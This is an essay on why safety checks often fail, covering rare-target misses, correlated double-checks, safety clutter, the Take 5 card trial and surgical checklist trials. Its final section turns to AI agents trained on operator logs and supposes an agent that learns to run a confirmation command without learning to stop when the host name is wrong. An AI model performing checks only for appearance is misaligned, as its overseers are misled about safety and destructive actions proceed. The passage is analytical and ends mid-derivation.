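A pilot has little reason to watch a yoke that has moved correctly 175 times in a row. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of such long runs in the laboratory for *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asking volunteers to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a fourfold increase and calls it the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases in which there is something to find.

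The problem barely shows in overall accuracy. At 1% prevalence, ten of 1,000 pictures contain a tool, and the volunteers would miss about three. If they raised no false alarms, they would still judge about 997 pictures correctly. Somebody who answered "no tool" every time without looking would get 990 right.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect extends beyond laboratory volunteers to trained radiologists, American airport security officers, and drivers watching for road hazards. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may also have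 been harder to recognize.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suggest that people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they respond too fast, sometimes even when they have seen the target. Participants who were allowed to correct their previous answer caught many of their mistakes. The pilot who says "set" before looking also responds too early, but usually doesn't get a second try.

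Eye-tracking studies point to another cause. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many misses happen because the searcher never looks at the target. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and examine less of each picture. A chance to correct the answer would not help much with these misses, because the searcher has seen nothing to prompt a correction.

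People may also demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they have become more reluctant to report a target, and not simply worse at telling weapons from harmless objects.

These causes can operate together, and their importance probably varies with the task. Stopping early matters most when searching a cluttered suitcase or a mammogram, where the target could be anywhere. A cockpit switch has a fixed place, so habit and expectation are more likely to explain a pilot's mistake. The effect also does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly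 easy.

### Why a second checker may add little

An obvious response is to have somebody else check too. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10% of faults. The share that gets past both of them is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, the second misses 10% of the faults the first missed, and together they miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of all faults. If both miss exactly the same faults, together they miss 10%. The second checker then contributes nothing, despite still catching 90% of faults individually.

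Keeping the checkers apart does not guarantee the lower figure, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 faults, 100 are hard to see and 900 are easy. Each checker misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones, which makes 82 + 18 = 100 misses, or 10% overall. Working separately, they will both miss about 67 of the hard faults (0.82 × 0.82 × 100) and hardly any of the easy ones. Nearly 7% of all faults therefore get past both checkers, instead of the 1% (10% of 10%) expected if all faults were equally hard to see. A rare fault is likely to be among the hard ones when everyone expects a normal reading.

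A second checker can also make the first less careful. If each relaxes because the other is there, and each now misses 30% of faults, together they will miss 9% even when their misses are independent, which is hardly better than one careful person working alone.

In the laboratory, having people search in pairs did not fix the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including having two people search together. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and the searchers learned whether they had been right. The pairs worked together, so the experiment does not show what two separate searches would have achieved.

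Airline pilots also work side by side, and they corrected only 18% of the deviations that Berman recorded. They may have noticed some of the others. In earlier simulator studies, pilots most often said they kept quiet about a colleague's error because it seemed too minor to mention, and next most often because they had not noticed it. Rank also mattered, since monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers at the controls, while monitoring first officers corrected only 12.1% of those made by captains. Crews omitted a required verification 113 times, and someone corrected the omission only once.

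A check is also less independent if the checker has already heard the answer. Pilots have to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off, and a chime sounds at the same point. In about 140 cases, the pilot left out the call or made it only after the chime. A call that only repeats the chime gives no protection if somebody has set the wrong altitude and the chime does not sound.

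Nurses face the same difficulty when they check medicines. In an independent double-check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's result, and then compares the two results. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "This is five milliliters for bed six, all right?" The second nurse then knows what answer is expected, and agreeing is easier than working out the dose independently. If the first nurse has misread the prescription, the second may misread it the same way.

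Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, watched nearly 300 nurses give about 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for roughly 3,500 of them, and the nurses nearly always made one. But more than 90% of these doses had a primed check, and only about 1% had an independent one. Among these doses, the researchers found no significant difference in errors between those that were double-checked and those that were not. There were too few independent checks to show whether they worked better.

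For the remaining doses, a second check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. Errors were less common when they did. The study doesn't show why, but a nurse who asks a colleague for an optional check may already suspect that something is wrong, which gives them both a reason to look.

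## Why organizations add and keep checks that change nothing

A hospital that learned its mandatory double-checks made no measurable difference would still find them hard to abolish. Somebody would have to sign the decision and explain it after the next overdose, whereas nobody has to explain why a useless check is still there.

Organizations therefore tend to collect such checks. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard credits Rae and his colleagues with coining the term "safety clutter" in 2018 to describe this buildup.

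### How safety work piles up

*Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the three mechanisms that Rae's group identified: duplication, generalization and over-specification. Duplication means doing several things that serve the same purpose. One supervisor told Raheemy and colleagues that a crew had three meetings for the same task on the same day, and that all three covered the danger of heat and what to do about it.

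Generalization means applying a rule to work that lacks the risk the rule was written for. In the talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020), one of Rae's co-authors, describes companies that required permits for high-risk jobs and then extended them to every job. Workers became very quick at filling in permits and stopped treating the dangerous jobs differently. Over-specification turns a simple precaution into a long procedure. On The Safety of Work, a podcast he presents with Rae, Provan mentions a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable product sold in supermarkets.

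Such requirements last because they are easier to add than to remove. In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a researcher in the same group, says that none of the organizations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, but all demanded strong evidence before removing one. Every accident, audit and safety meeting is also an occasion to propose something new, while hardly any regular event prompts people to drop something old. Shire calls the result a "ratchet effect".

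If a company adds ten requirements a year and drops 2% of those it has, the total climbs toward 500, where the 2% dropped equals the ten added. If it dropped 10% a year, the total would level off at 100. When difficulty in removing requirements keeps the rate at 2% instead of 10%, the company ends up with five times as many, even if every addition was a sensible response to something that went wrong that year.

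For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in Australian construction. A consultant said that a safe work method statement, the document that sets out how to do a high-risk job safely, starts short and gains a passage after every incident or near miss, until it runs to 20, 30 or even 50 pages. An employers' representative said that companies then added a short hazard card because they knew nobody was reading the long document, so workers now had both.

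Organizations sometimes keep a requirement after the reason for it is gone. A contractor told Lim and colleagues about a company whose staff had to fill in a form to plan each car journey. The company kept the form even after it fitted trackers that showed where every vehicle was. Provan tells what may be the same story. When he asked why people still filled in the form, staff said they needed to know where drivers were going, then agreed that they probably didn't need it anymore. Raheemy and colleagues spent about 200 hours on 11 construction sites and held long discussions with 29 safety professionals. They heard of induction training about work that the job no longer involved. One participant received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and suspected that management just wanted the numbers.

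Lim and colleagues say that the industry does not agree on what counts as clutter and that nobody has tested the effects of removing it. Raheemy and colleagues treat clutter as dependent on how people carry out an activity, so a briefing may be valuable on one site and a waste of time on the next. They relied on practitioners' opinions of what was useless, which can vary by role, and did not measure any effect on injuries.

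Provan gives an example of how wrong such opinions can be. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted to scrap their hazard cards because the cards were in English, which the workers didn't speak. The managers didn't know how the cards were being filled in. Provan found that the supervisors, who did speak English, sat down with 10 or 12 workers before the job, asked each of them about it and wrote the answers on their cards. He thought it was the best discussion of its kind he had seen in 20 years. He also credits it with the mine's good injury record, though no one could establish that from a visit.

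### The Take 5 trial

The mine in Papua New Guinea collected 300 or 400 cards a day. Another mine that Provan visited also collected hundreds a day, and its managers offered the number as proof that the cards worked. He had them go through all of the previous month's cards, about 8,000, and they found two that named a hazard. The same worker had filled in both, on consecutive days, to report a broken machine. The machine was still broken on the third day, but the job needed doing, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes.

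A card that names no hazard may still have made somebody look around, so counting such cards can't show whether the cards help. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) reports a more direct test, in which a construction site used the cards heavily for two weeks and later banned them.

The card is the written part of the Take 5, the hazard check that Rae described to the Australian inspectors. The check has more than thirty other names. The worker answers a list of yes-or-no questions, writes down the hazards and the precautions against them, and signs. Havinga and colleagues trace the card to older practices in which workers wrote little or nothing. Supervisors in Quebec's mines carried a card with five points to go through with each pair of workers, and other companies just urged people to stop and think for a few seconds before a dangerous task. Safety programs built on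 written observations became popular in the 1980s, and the researchers think companies then started to want proof that workers had stopped to think. They admit the evidence for this history is thin.

About 80 people worked on the site during the trial, 30 to 40 of them on any one day. The front of their card had 11 boxes to tick, about things such as safe access and whether the worker felt safe doing the task. Anyone who answered "no" was supposed to resolve the problem or see the supervisor before turning the card over. The back had six rows for hazards and precautions. Completed cards served as tickets in a monthly draw for prizes such as tools, and the best card won a separate prize. Apart from the judging for that prize, almost nobody read the cards unless there had been an accident. Workers handed in about 100 a month, although the rules, read strictly, required more than 2,000.

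| Phase | Length | Rule about the cards | Cards per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 weeks | Existing policy, seldom enforced | About 5 |
| Intensive use | 2 weeks | At least three per worker per day | 101 |
| Optional use | 4 weeks | Workers decide for themselves | 8.7 |
| No use | 2 weeks | Cards banned | None reported |
| Optional use | 4 weeks | Workers decide for themselves | 11.0 |

Before the intensive phase, the workers discussed what the cards were for and agreed to fill in three a day. Managers reminded them every morning, and there was a reward if the whole site complied. The workers then completed about as many cards in a day as they had previously done in a month.

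A researcher regularly visited the site, watched the crews work and asked them about how they worked. He also counted behaviors that the team took as signs of heedfulness, such as testing a tool or keeping a lookout for a colleague. Heedfulness meant attention to oneself, other people, rules, equipment, surroundings and time. If the cards made people more alert, these behaviors should have become more common in the intensive phase and rarer during the ban.

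They did neither, and the researchers never saw a worker change a plan while filling in a card or just after. Workers did change their plans at other times. Some went back to the workshop for a different tool after seeing the site, and others changed their plans after a colleague or supervisor said something.

The way workers filled in the cards helps explain this. They usually did it in advance. One man showed the researcher a booklet he had already completed, a truck operator filled in all three of the day's cards each morning, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. A few people filled in theirs after the job, when they could write down what they had done. One worker, who knew where the boxes were on the page, joked, "Do you want to see me do one blind?" In some crews, one person filled in everyone's card while the others set up and paid no attention to what it said.

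A Take 5 card that someone completes in the canteen for next week's job is an empty check, because nothing at the site can affect the answers. The nurses who ticked the debriefing box before the operation had the same problem, but they were recording a debriefing that colleagues were supposed to hold separately, whereas workers were meant to look for hazards while filling in the Take 5 card. Many cards also described the job wrongly, listing precautions that workers did not take and leaving out ones that they did.

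### How far the trial can be trusted

Havinga and colleagues argue that the card was tested under conditions about as favorable as they could be. The managers believed in it, the workers had agreed to use it properly for only two weeks, and a researcher was watching. This is a good argument against blaming the result on misuse and expecting better enforcement to help. But requiring three cards a day, whether or not the work had changed, gave people with routine jobs a strong reason to fill them in together. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about a card that workers must use only for unfamiliar tasks. Still, they could have used it that way in the optional phases, and nobody saw a card change a plan then either.

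The measure of heedfulness was coarse. The researchers sorted each count into one of five bands, the highest being "more than 50 times", so a behavior could have doubled from 60 occurrences to 120 without changing bands. Their published table compares the intensive phase with the ban for 40 behaviors at four contractors, and every count falls in the same band in both phases. This is odd, since chance alone should have pushed a few counts into a different band. The observer also knew which phase the site was in, and some of the behaviors, such as smoking, eating ice cream or calling a colleague "mate", had little to do with hazards. The finding that no plan changed is stronger, because it depends on events that an observer would have noticed.

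The trial was too small to detect an effect on accidents. Thirty-five people working eight hours a day for ten days work 2,800 hours in total. At an assumed rate of ten serious injuries per million hours, that gives 0.03 expected injuries in a two-week phase, so a card that halved the rate would have looked the same as one that did nothing. The phases were also too short to show whether people learn anything from the cards over time, and the site had few novices. Havinga and colleagues say they saw similar habits on other sites, but they ran the experiment on only one.

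### Useful for somebody else

At the start of the intensive phase, people on the site generally accepted that the card was useful, but nobody told the researchers that it was improving their own safety at the time. Experienced workers said it would help novices, though when asked, they said they had learned from older colleagues instead. Novices saw the card as something that others expected of them. People doing ordinary work thought it made sense for dangerous jobs, such as those in confined spaces, but people working in confined spaces did not find it helpful either.

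Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect. It resembles pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject an idea but go along with it because they wrongly think the others accept it. The difference is that people here sincerely supported the card on behalf of others. A manager who asked workers on the site whether Take 5s were worthwhile could have found a majority in favor without finding anyone who benefited. To discover the problem, the manager would have had to ask each worker what the card had changed that day.

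### Paperwork as protection from blame

During the two weeks when site management had banned the cards, the researcher found a crew filling them in before a risky job that was new to them. The workers explained that they wanted to "cover their ass". On another day during the ban, heavy pipes fell off a crane in an incident involving the same crew. Site management then told the workers to fill in a card.

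Their fear had some basis. Havinga and colleagues confirmed that investigators read the cards after accidents, looking for evidence that workers knew about a hazard or were generally diligent. Workers said people commonly correct a card after an incident, or write a new one, to fit what happened. They said some also rearrange the site to make it look as if more precautions were in place. This was the only situation in which any worker described changing the site to match a card.

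Paperwork that people use to protect themselves is hard to abolish one form at a time. When the crews had to work without Take 5 cards, they wrote more on their permits. In a separate trial that cut the number of written permits, site managers told workers to put more effort into their Take 5s because no permit would cover them if something went wrong.

Companies also keep checks to protect themselves. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that some companies keep outdated policies because they fear the consequences if they change one and an accident follows. Union representatives complained that the documents let employers blame whoever had filled in a form wrongly. Provan says that when he asks people why they don't remove a safety activity they know is ineffective, about two-thirds mention legal liability. The other third worry that the activity may be keeping somebody safe after all.

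The protection may be weaker than people hope. Provan, who is not a lawyer, points out that a company whose own rules demand a card before every job gives prosecutors an easy case if they find a job without one. A contractor similarly told Lim and colleagues that if the company's system calls for a written record and a worker makes the check without writing it down, the company has broken its own rules even though the work was safe.

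### Structure kept for the sake of legitimacy

Fear of blame explains why a crew might want to carry a card, but not why investigators and courts would accept the card as a sign of care. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt departments, policies and procedures to coordinate work, as the usual theory at the time held, but also because the law, the professions and public opinion regard them as proper. A company that lacks them looks negligent, even if it works well. One of the paper's examples is the "No Smoking" sign, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the economic forecast that nobody reads, which managers can use to show they were prudent if their plan fails.

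Official procedures are general, but the work varies from day to day. Workers who followed the procedures closely would often do the job badly, and managers who inspected the work closely would document how seldom it matched the procedures. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations avoid this problem by "decoupling" the procedures from the work. Such organizations keep the official structure, let people sort out the work informally and make inspection ceremonial. Outsiders often cooperate by taking what they see at face value. The surgical checklist in Ontario fits this description well, since neither the province nor the hospital's chart reviewers checked what had happened in the operating room.

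Nobody has to be cynical for this to happen. Meyer and Rowan stress that decoupled organizations depend on confidence and good faith, and that employees who feel trusted often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They take no position on whether such organizations are less effective overall.

Their paper illustrates its theory with examples but does not test it. The Take 5 trial gives the theory some support. Havinga and colleagues report that the people who believed most firmly in the card had jobs that involved demonstrating safety to others, and these people were badly placed to see what it did on site. The theory explains other cases less well. The staff who kept the journey form after the trackers arrived do not seem to have been protecting anyone's reputation, since they gave it up in conversation as soon as Provan asked about it. They may never have had a reason to think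 about it.

Audits increase the pressure to appear safe. The accounting scholar Michael Power has argued since the 1990s that the spread of auditing pushes organizations to make their work auditable, which in practice means documenting it. Havinga and colleagues draw on this argument to explain why companies wanted workers to fill in a card instead of just pausing to think. Lim and colleagues interviewed one contractor who had been through nine audits in 20 days and another who dealt with four or five outside auditors a year. Each of those auditors had a different idea of what the safety system should contain, and the contractor kept rewriting it to suit them. Rae describes on The Safety of Work how staff at one site had to create a hazard so that a visiting manager could check that they had controlled it.

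The sociologist Lee Clarke applied similar reasoning to disasters in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control things that nobody knows how to control, such as a huge oil spill at sea or the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident. The planners have little relevant experience, so the plan mainly serves to persuade regulators and the public that somebody is in charge. A Take 5 card is also reassuring, but it deals with familiar hazards that a crew can do something about. A construction company can also find out in any ordinary month whether its cards work, while an oil company may not find out whether its plan works until there is a spill.

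### Records for accountability and learning

A form that does not affect today's job may still be worth keeping, because it may help managers improve next year's or help an investigator establish what happened. The flight recorder on the business jet at Bedford did not make the pilots check their controls, but it let investigators establish that they had skipped the full check before nearly every takeoff. The business aviation association then looked for the same omission in other operators' flight data. Both sets of data were useful because the pilots did not write the records themselves and because somebody eventually read them.

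Take 5 cards usually fail on both counts. Workers on the trial site wrote down hazards that fitted into a few words and left out the more skillful things they did, such as an electrician's choice of method and tools to limit time in a confined space. Managers did not go through the cards for new hazards and had never intended to, so the trial shows little about a card that a company designs for reporting hazards and actually reads. At Provan's mine, the worker with the broken machine had written an accurate report two days running, but nobody acted on it.

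A completed card, like a box that nurses tick every time, is weak evidence about a particular worker, because careful and careless workers can both hand one in. A missing card is weak evidence too. Before the trial, workers handed in only about one in twenty of the cards that the strictest reading of the rules required, so an investigator would have found most cards missing whether or not there had been an accident.

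Using the same card to help workers notice hazards and to record what they knew makes it worse at both. A worker who honestly writes down a hazard and then carries on has created evidence that they knew about the danger, so it is safer to write something vague. Havinga and colleagues would like companies to give up the cards, but they are even more insistent that investigators should stop reading them. That would remove one reason for defensive answers, but investigators would lose the card as evidence of what a worker knew.

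The alliance responsible for Logan Water's construction projects in Queensland funded the Take 5 trial. The client's own account, the Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, reports that the research found Logan Water's version of the Take 5 to be a waste of time that should be dropped, while permits attracted a lot of clutter but were still useful. A permit can be filled in as badly as a Take 5 card, but someone other than the worker uses it to authorize the job or coordinate it with other work, and so has a reason to read it before the job begins.

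## When checklists do make work safer

Surgical checklist paperwork is often wrong, but the checklist has also had good results in trials that counted complications and deaths rather than ticked boxes. Those trials are evidence that checklists can make work safer and aren't only for show.

### Trials that counted complications and deaths

The WHO piloted its surgical checklist in eight hospitals, ranging from large ones in Seattle and London to a rural one in Ifakara, Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients who had operations before and after the hospitals introduced it. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half.

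One of the lower-income hospitals had none of the safety policies that the researchers asked about beforehand. Its staff gave antibiotics at the right time to 30% of the patients who needed them before the checklist, and to 96% with it. Surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The overall result stayed significant when the researchers left out any one of the eight hospitals, so it did not depend on this one. Besides reminding staff what to do, the checklist led three hospitals to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common.

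A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that the hospitals were improving anyway. To address this, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, three or four weeks apart. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every specialty eventually gets the checklist, and the researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting. Doctors recorded complications as usual, and the researchers did not tell the operating room staff which outcomes they were studying.

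In the biggest study, reported in 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared three months before each of 101 Ontario hospitals adopted a checklist with three months after, and found almost no difference.

| Study | Comparison | Operations before and after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals in eight countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
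| Haugen and colleagues | Random order, five specialties at two hospitals | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9% to 12.4% | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | No significant change | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |

Haugen and colleagues give more prominence to a lower complication rate, 11.5%, which leaves out 820 operations where the team skipped some or all of the checklist. The 12.4% in the table is fairer, because teams may be more likely to skip the checklist when the patient is in poor condition. The Norwegian death rates do leave those operations out. Orthopedic operations, which had relatively few complications, made up a third of the sample before the checklist and more than half afterward. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice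 as high without the checklist. But they randomized the order of only five specialties and treated operations within a specialty as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

*Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist and Postoperative Outcomes* (Chaudhary, Varma and colleagues, 2015) describes a smaller randomized trial of 700 consecutive patients in India. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the trial also reports fewer complications and deaths in the checklist group.

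### Why Ontario saw so little change

One explanation is that the pilot overstated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues argued that hospitals seldom improve so much within a year by chance, and they found that having study staff in the room did not account for the change. But at one of their high-income hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams took all six of the precautions that the researchers tracked in 94% of operations both before and after the checklist. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped. Or something unrelated to the checklist may have reduced complications, in which case it may have done so at the other hospitals too.

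Low risk is another possible explanation, since Ontario's patients seldom died even before the checklist. Low risk makes a benefit hard to detect in a small study. At the pilot's four high-income hospitals, for example, deaths fell by a third, from 0.9% to 0.6%, but the change was not statistically significant. The Ontario study had enough patients to detect a fall of that size, which would have meant about 250 fewer deaths in the three months after adoption. The actual difference was about 64, which could be chance. The study is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with anything like the halving of deaths in the pilot. Low risk could also have reduced the benefit itself, if Ontario's teams were already taking most of the precautions on the list.

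The remaining explanation is that many hospitals adopted the checklist only on paper. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, gives poor compliance and limited training as possible reasons for the Ontario result. Urbach and colleagues relied on each hospital to report when it had adopted a checklist. The nurses who ticked the debriefing box before the operation also worked in Ontario.

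A comparison in New Zealand shows how much it matters how a hospital adopts the checklist. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, observed 100 operations at one of the WHO's pilot hospitals and 100 at a similar hospital nearby, which had worked the checklist into its existing routine on its own. Teams at the pilot hospital did the sign-in in 96% of operations and the time-out in 99%, compared with 31% and 48% at the other hospital. A study that counted both hospitals as having adopted the checklist would average two quite different practices.

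But when teams at the neighboring hospital did hold a sign-in or time-out, staff from two or more professions were engaged in it more often than at the pilot hospital. Surgeons, anesthetists and nurses shared the job of leading the checklist there, whereas nurses always led it at the pilot hospital. Hannam and colleagues did not compare patients' outcomes, so we can't tell from their study whether a checklist that teams nearly always read out is better than one they use less often but take more seriously.

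The results were more hopeful in South Carolina, where, according to Patient Safety Solutions, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary 12-step program to introduce the checklist and win over the staff. The death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at those hospitals, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that volunteer for such a program and complete it may well be improving in other ways.

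### Whether finishing the checklist helps

If the checklist works only when teams use it, patients should do better when teams complete more of it. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, 2016) covered 6,714 patients in five hospitals of England's National Health Service. Teams did at least one of the checklist's three parts in 96.7% of operations but all three in only 62.1%. Complications followed 16.9% of operations in which the team skipped the checklist and 9.7% of those in which it did all three parts. After adjustment for the patient's health and the type of operation, completing the full checklist was associated with 43% lower odds of a complication. The study found no effect on deaths, but there were too few deaths to detect one.

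The best-known evidence on deaths comes from a study of 25,513 adults by van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), cited in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*. The odds of death were 56% lower when the team had completed the checklist, but an incomplete checklist made no significant difference.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a crisis can cause both the incomplete checklist and the death. A team may skip the questions when a patient is bleeding heavily, and a patient who dies on the table may never get a sign-out. A team's carefulness may also lead it both to finish its checklists and to look after its patients better. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of its users' attitudes.

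The Norwegian researchers later tested the idea in more detail, using data from 3,702 operations at one of the trial's hospitals (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*). Where teams used the whole checklist, they gave antibiotics before the first cut in 69% of operations, compared with 55% before the hospital introduced the checklist. They also used warm-air blankets more often, which matters because cold patients bleed more and get more infections.

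But infections also fell in the 256 operations where the team used no part of the checklist. The infection rate was 7.4% before the checklist was introduced, and afterward it was 3.9% in those operations and 3.3% in the ones where teams used the full checklist. Teams that skipped it gave antibiotics on time less often than teams had before, so much of the drop in infections must have come from something else, such as a general improvement at the hospital or a different mix of patients. Breathing complications fit the theory better. Their rate was 8.3% before the checklist, 7.8% where teams skipped it and 3.4% where they used all of it.

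The checklist probably prevents some complications when hospitals put real effort into it. In Norway, members of the project team gave advice in the operating rooms, met the staff after two weeks and after two months, and posted compliance rates on the walls. Ontario's experience suggests that a hospital that only announces a checklist and collects the forms should expect much less benefit.

### Pointing and calling

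A check can look like theater and still work. A Japanese train driver approaching a signal points at it and calls out what it shows, even when alone in the cab. Station staff do the same with doors and platform edges. The practice is about a century old and has spread to Japanese factories and building sites.

Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested pointing and calling in the 1990s by asking volunteers to press the right button in response to a signal. When they just pressed the button, they made 2.38 mistakes per 100 attempts. Pointing alone reduced this to 1.50, calling alone to 1.00, and doing both to 0.38, about 84% fewer mistakes than when they just pressed the button.

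Pointing and calling may reduce errors for several reasons. It is hard to point accurately at something without looking at it. People who say aloud what a signal shows also hear their own words and may notice that they are wrong. Both actions take time, which helps with the mistakes people make by answering too fast. Calling is not enough by itself, since the crew of Delta 1141 called out flap settings that they had apparently not looked at. If the first officer had also had to put a finger on the flap handle, he would have been more likely to notice its position.

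We can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit lasts over years of work, or how many accidents the practice has prevented. The volunteers were doing something new for a short time, and their mistakes were slips in choosing a button. A driver passes thousands of signals, nearly all of them showing what the driver expects, and after some years might point and call "clear" out of habit.

New York's subway uses a version that is harder to fake. Before opening the doors, the conductor has to point at a striped board above the platform. The board is opposite the conductor's window only when the train has stopped in the right place, so if the train has overshot, the board isn't there to point at.

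### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Pointing and calling leaves the driver no discretion, while the New Zealand hospital used a good deal of discretion in fitting the checklist into its own routine. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a review of research on safety rules by Andrew Hale and David Borys, describes the disagreement over how much discretion to allow.

On one view, rules are limits on behavior. Experts work out in advance the safest way to do a job, workers follow it, and a violation is an error that managers should prevent. There are good reasons for this view. A procedure writer can think calmly about a danger that a worker may meet once in a career, and can draw on accidents at other companies. Rules help newcomers make up for their lack of experience. They also let people predict what their colleagues will do, which matters when one person is working on a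 cable and another controls the power. The experienced pilots at Bedford show what can happen when experts decide for themselves that a check is unnecessary.

On the other view, rules are resources for skilled people. No rule covers every situation, so part of being good at a job is judging whether a rule fits and knowing how to adapt it when it doesn't. The airline mechanics with their unofficial notes worked this way. On this view, if managers punish every departure from the rules, people will learn to hide their departures and nobody will correct the bad rules. The weakness is that workers may not know why a rule exists, so an adaptation that saves time every day can remove a protection that somebody else is counting on.

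Hale and Borys recommend that companies maintain their rules continually. Workers should help write them and report where they do not fit, and managers should revise or scrap the ones that fail. How much freedom workers should have depends on the task. A strict rule suits a step that is nearly always the same and disastrous to get wrong, such as confirming which leg to amputate. Deciding how to deal with unexpected bleeding needs more judgment.

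The surgical checklist requires every team to confirm the patient and the site, but the WHO encourages hospitals to adapt the list. The Norwegian version included items on keeping patients warm, and use of warm-air blankets increased.

### What the working checks have in common

At time-out, somebody asks whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. This is a good model for a checklist question because it concerns one definite fact, the answer may well be no, and the team can still fix the problem before the surgeon starts cutting. A question about whether a worker feels safe, like the one on the Take 5 card, gives people much less to look for. When the Harvard School of Public Health announced the pilot's results, it advised making checklists short and extremely simple and testing them carefully in the real world. However, the trials tested whole checklists, so they cannot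 show how much any single feature contributes.

Even a well-written checklist item can fail. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes audits of 136 operations at a hospital in Graz, Austria. The nurse coordinating the checklist was supposed to tick a box only after somebody had answered the question. Observers twice noted that items were ticked when nobody had answered them, and twice that the coordinator answered the question as well as asking it. A "no" from the surgeon could not have affected those ticks. The Ontario form had a similar fault, since most nurses did not regard its "no" box as a real option.

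A "no" to a checklist item also has to stop the work. In one of the Graz operations, somebody mentioned a mismatch in the site of the operation during the time-out, and the team carried on with the time-out anyway. The item had brought the problem into the open, but nobody halted the procedure to sort it out. Calling a halt is a lot to ask of a nurse if the surgeon outranks everyone in the room, unless the hospital has made it clear beforehand that anybody may do so and that the surgeon must wait.

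Timing caused the most trouble in Graz. In 2015, 16 of the 54 problems observers noted were time-outs held too early, before the whole team had arrived. The sign-out often came too late, while the surgeon was closing the skin or afterward. Unlike the time-out, which comes before the first cut, the sign-out isn't tied to a specific event. If the team waits until the wound is closed to confirm the sponge count, the surgeon may have to reopen it to look for a missing sponge.

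## What an agent learns by copying a careful operator's visible steps

Confirming the host name before deleting a database is a good check because it concerns one definite fact, it happens while the operator can still stop, and a wrong name should end the job. A model that learns from the logs of careful operators will almost certainly learn to run the command that checks the name. Whether it also learns to stop at a wrong name depends on how often the logs show an operator stopping, and on what the model had learned before it saw them.

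### What the training objective rewards

During imitation learning, the model assigns a probability to each action the operator might take next, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded action more probable. The loss for each recorded action is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 nats for an action assigned a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 50%, and 4.6 nats for 1%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write the objective for language agents as the sum of these losses over all the recorded actions, and they note that developers train most such agents this way.

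Suppose the database job has only one check. Let x be the request, c the command that confirms the host name, r the name that the machine returns, and a what the operator does next, which is either to delete or to stop. The loss for one episode is then:

loss = −log p(c | x) − log p(a | x, c, r)

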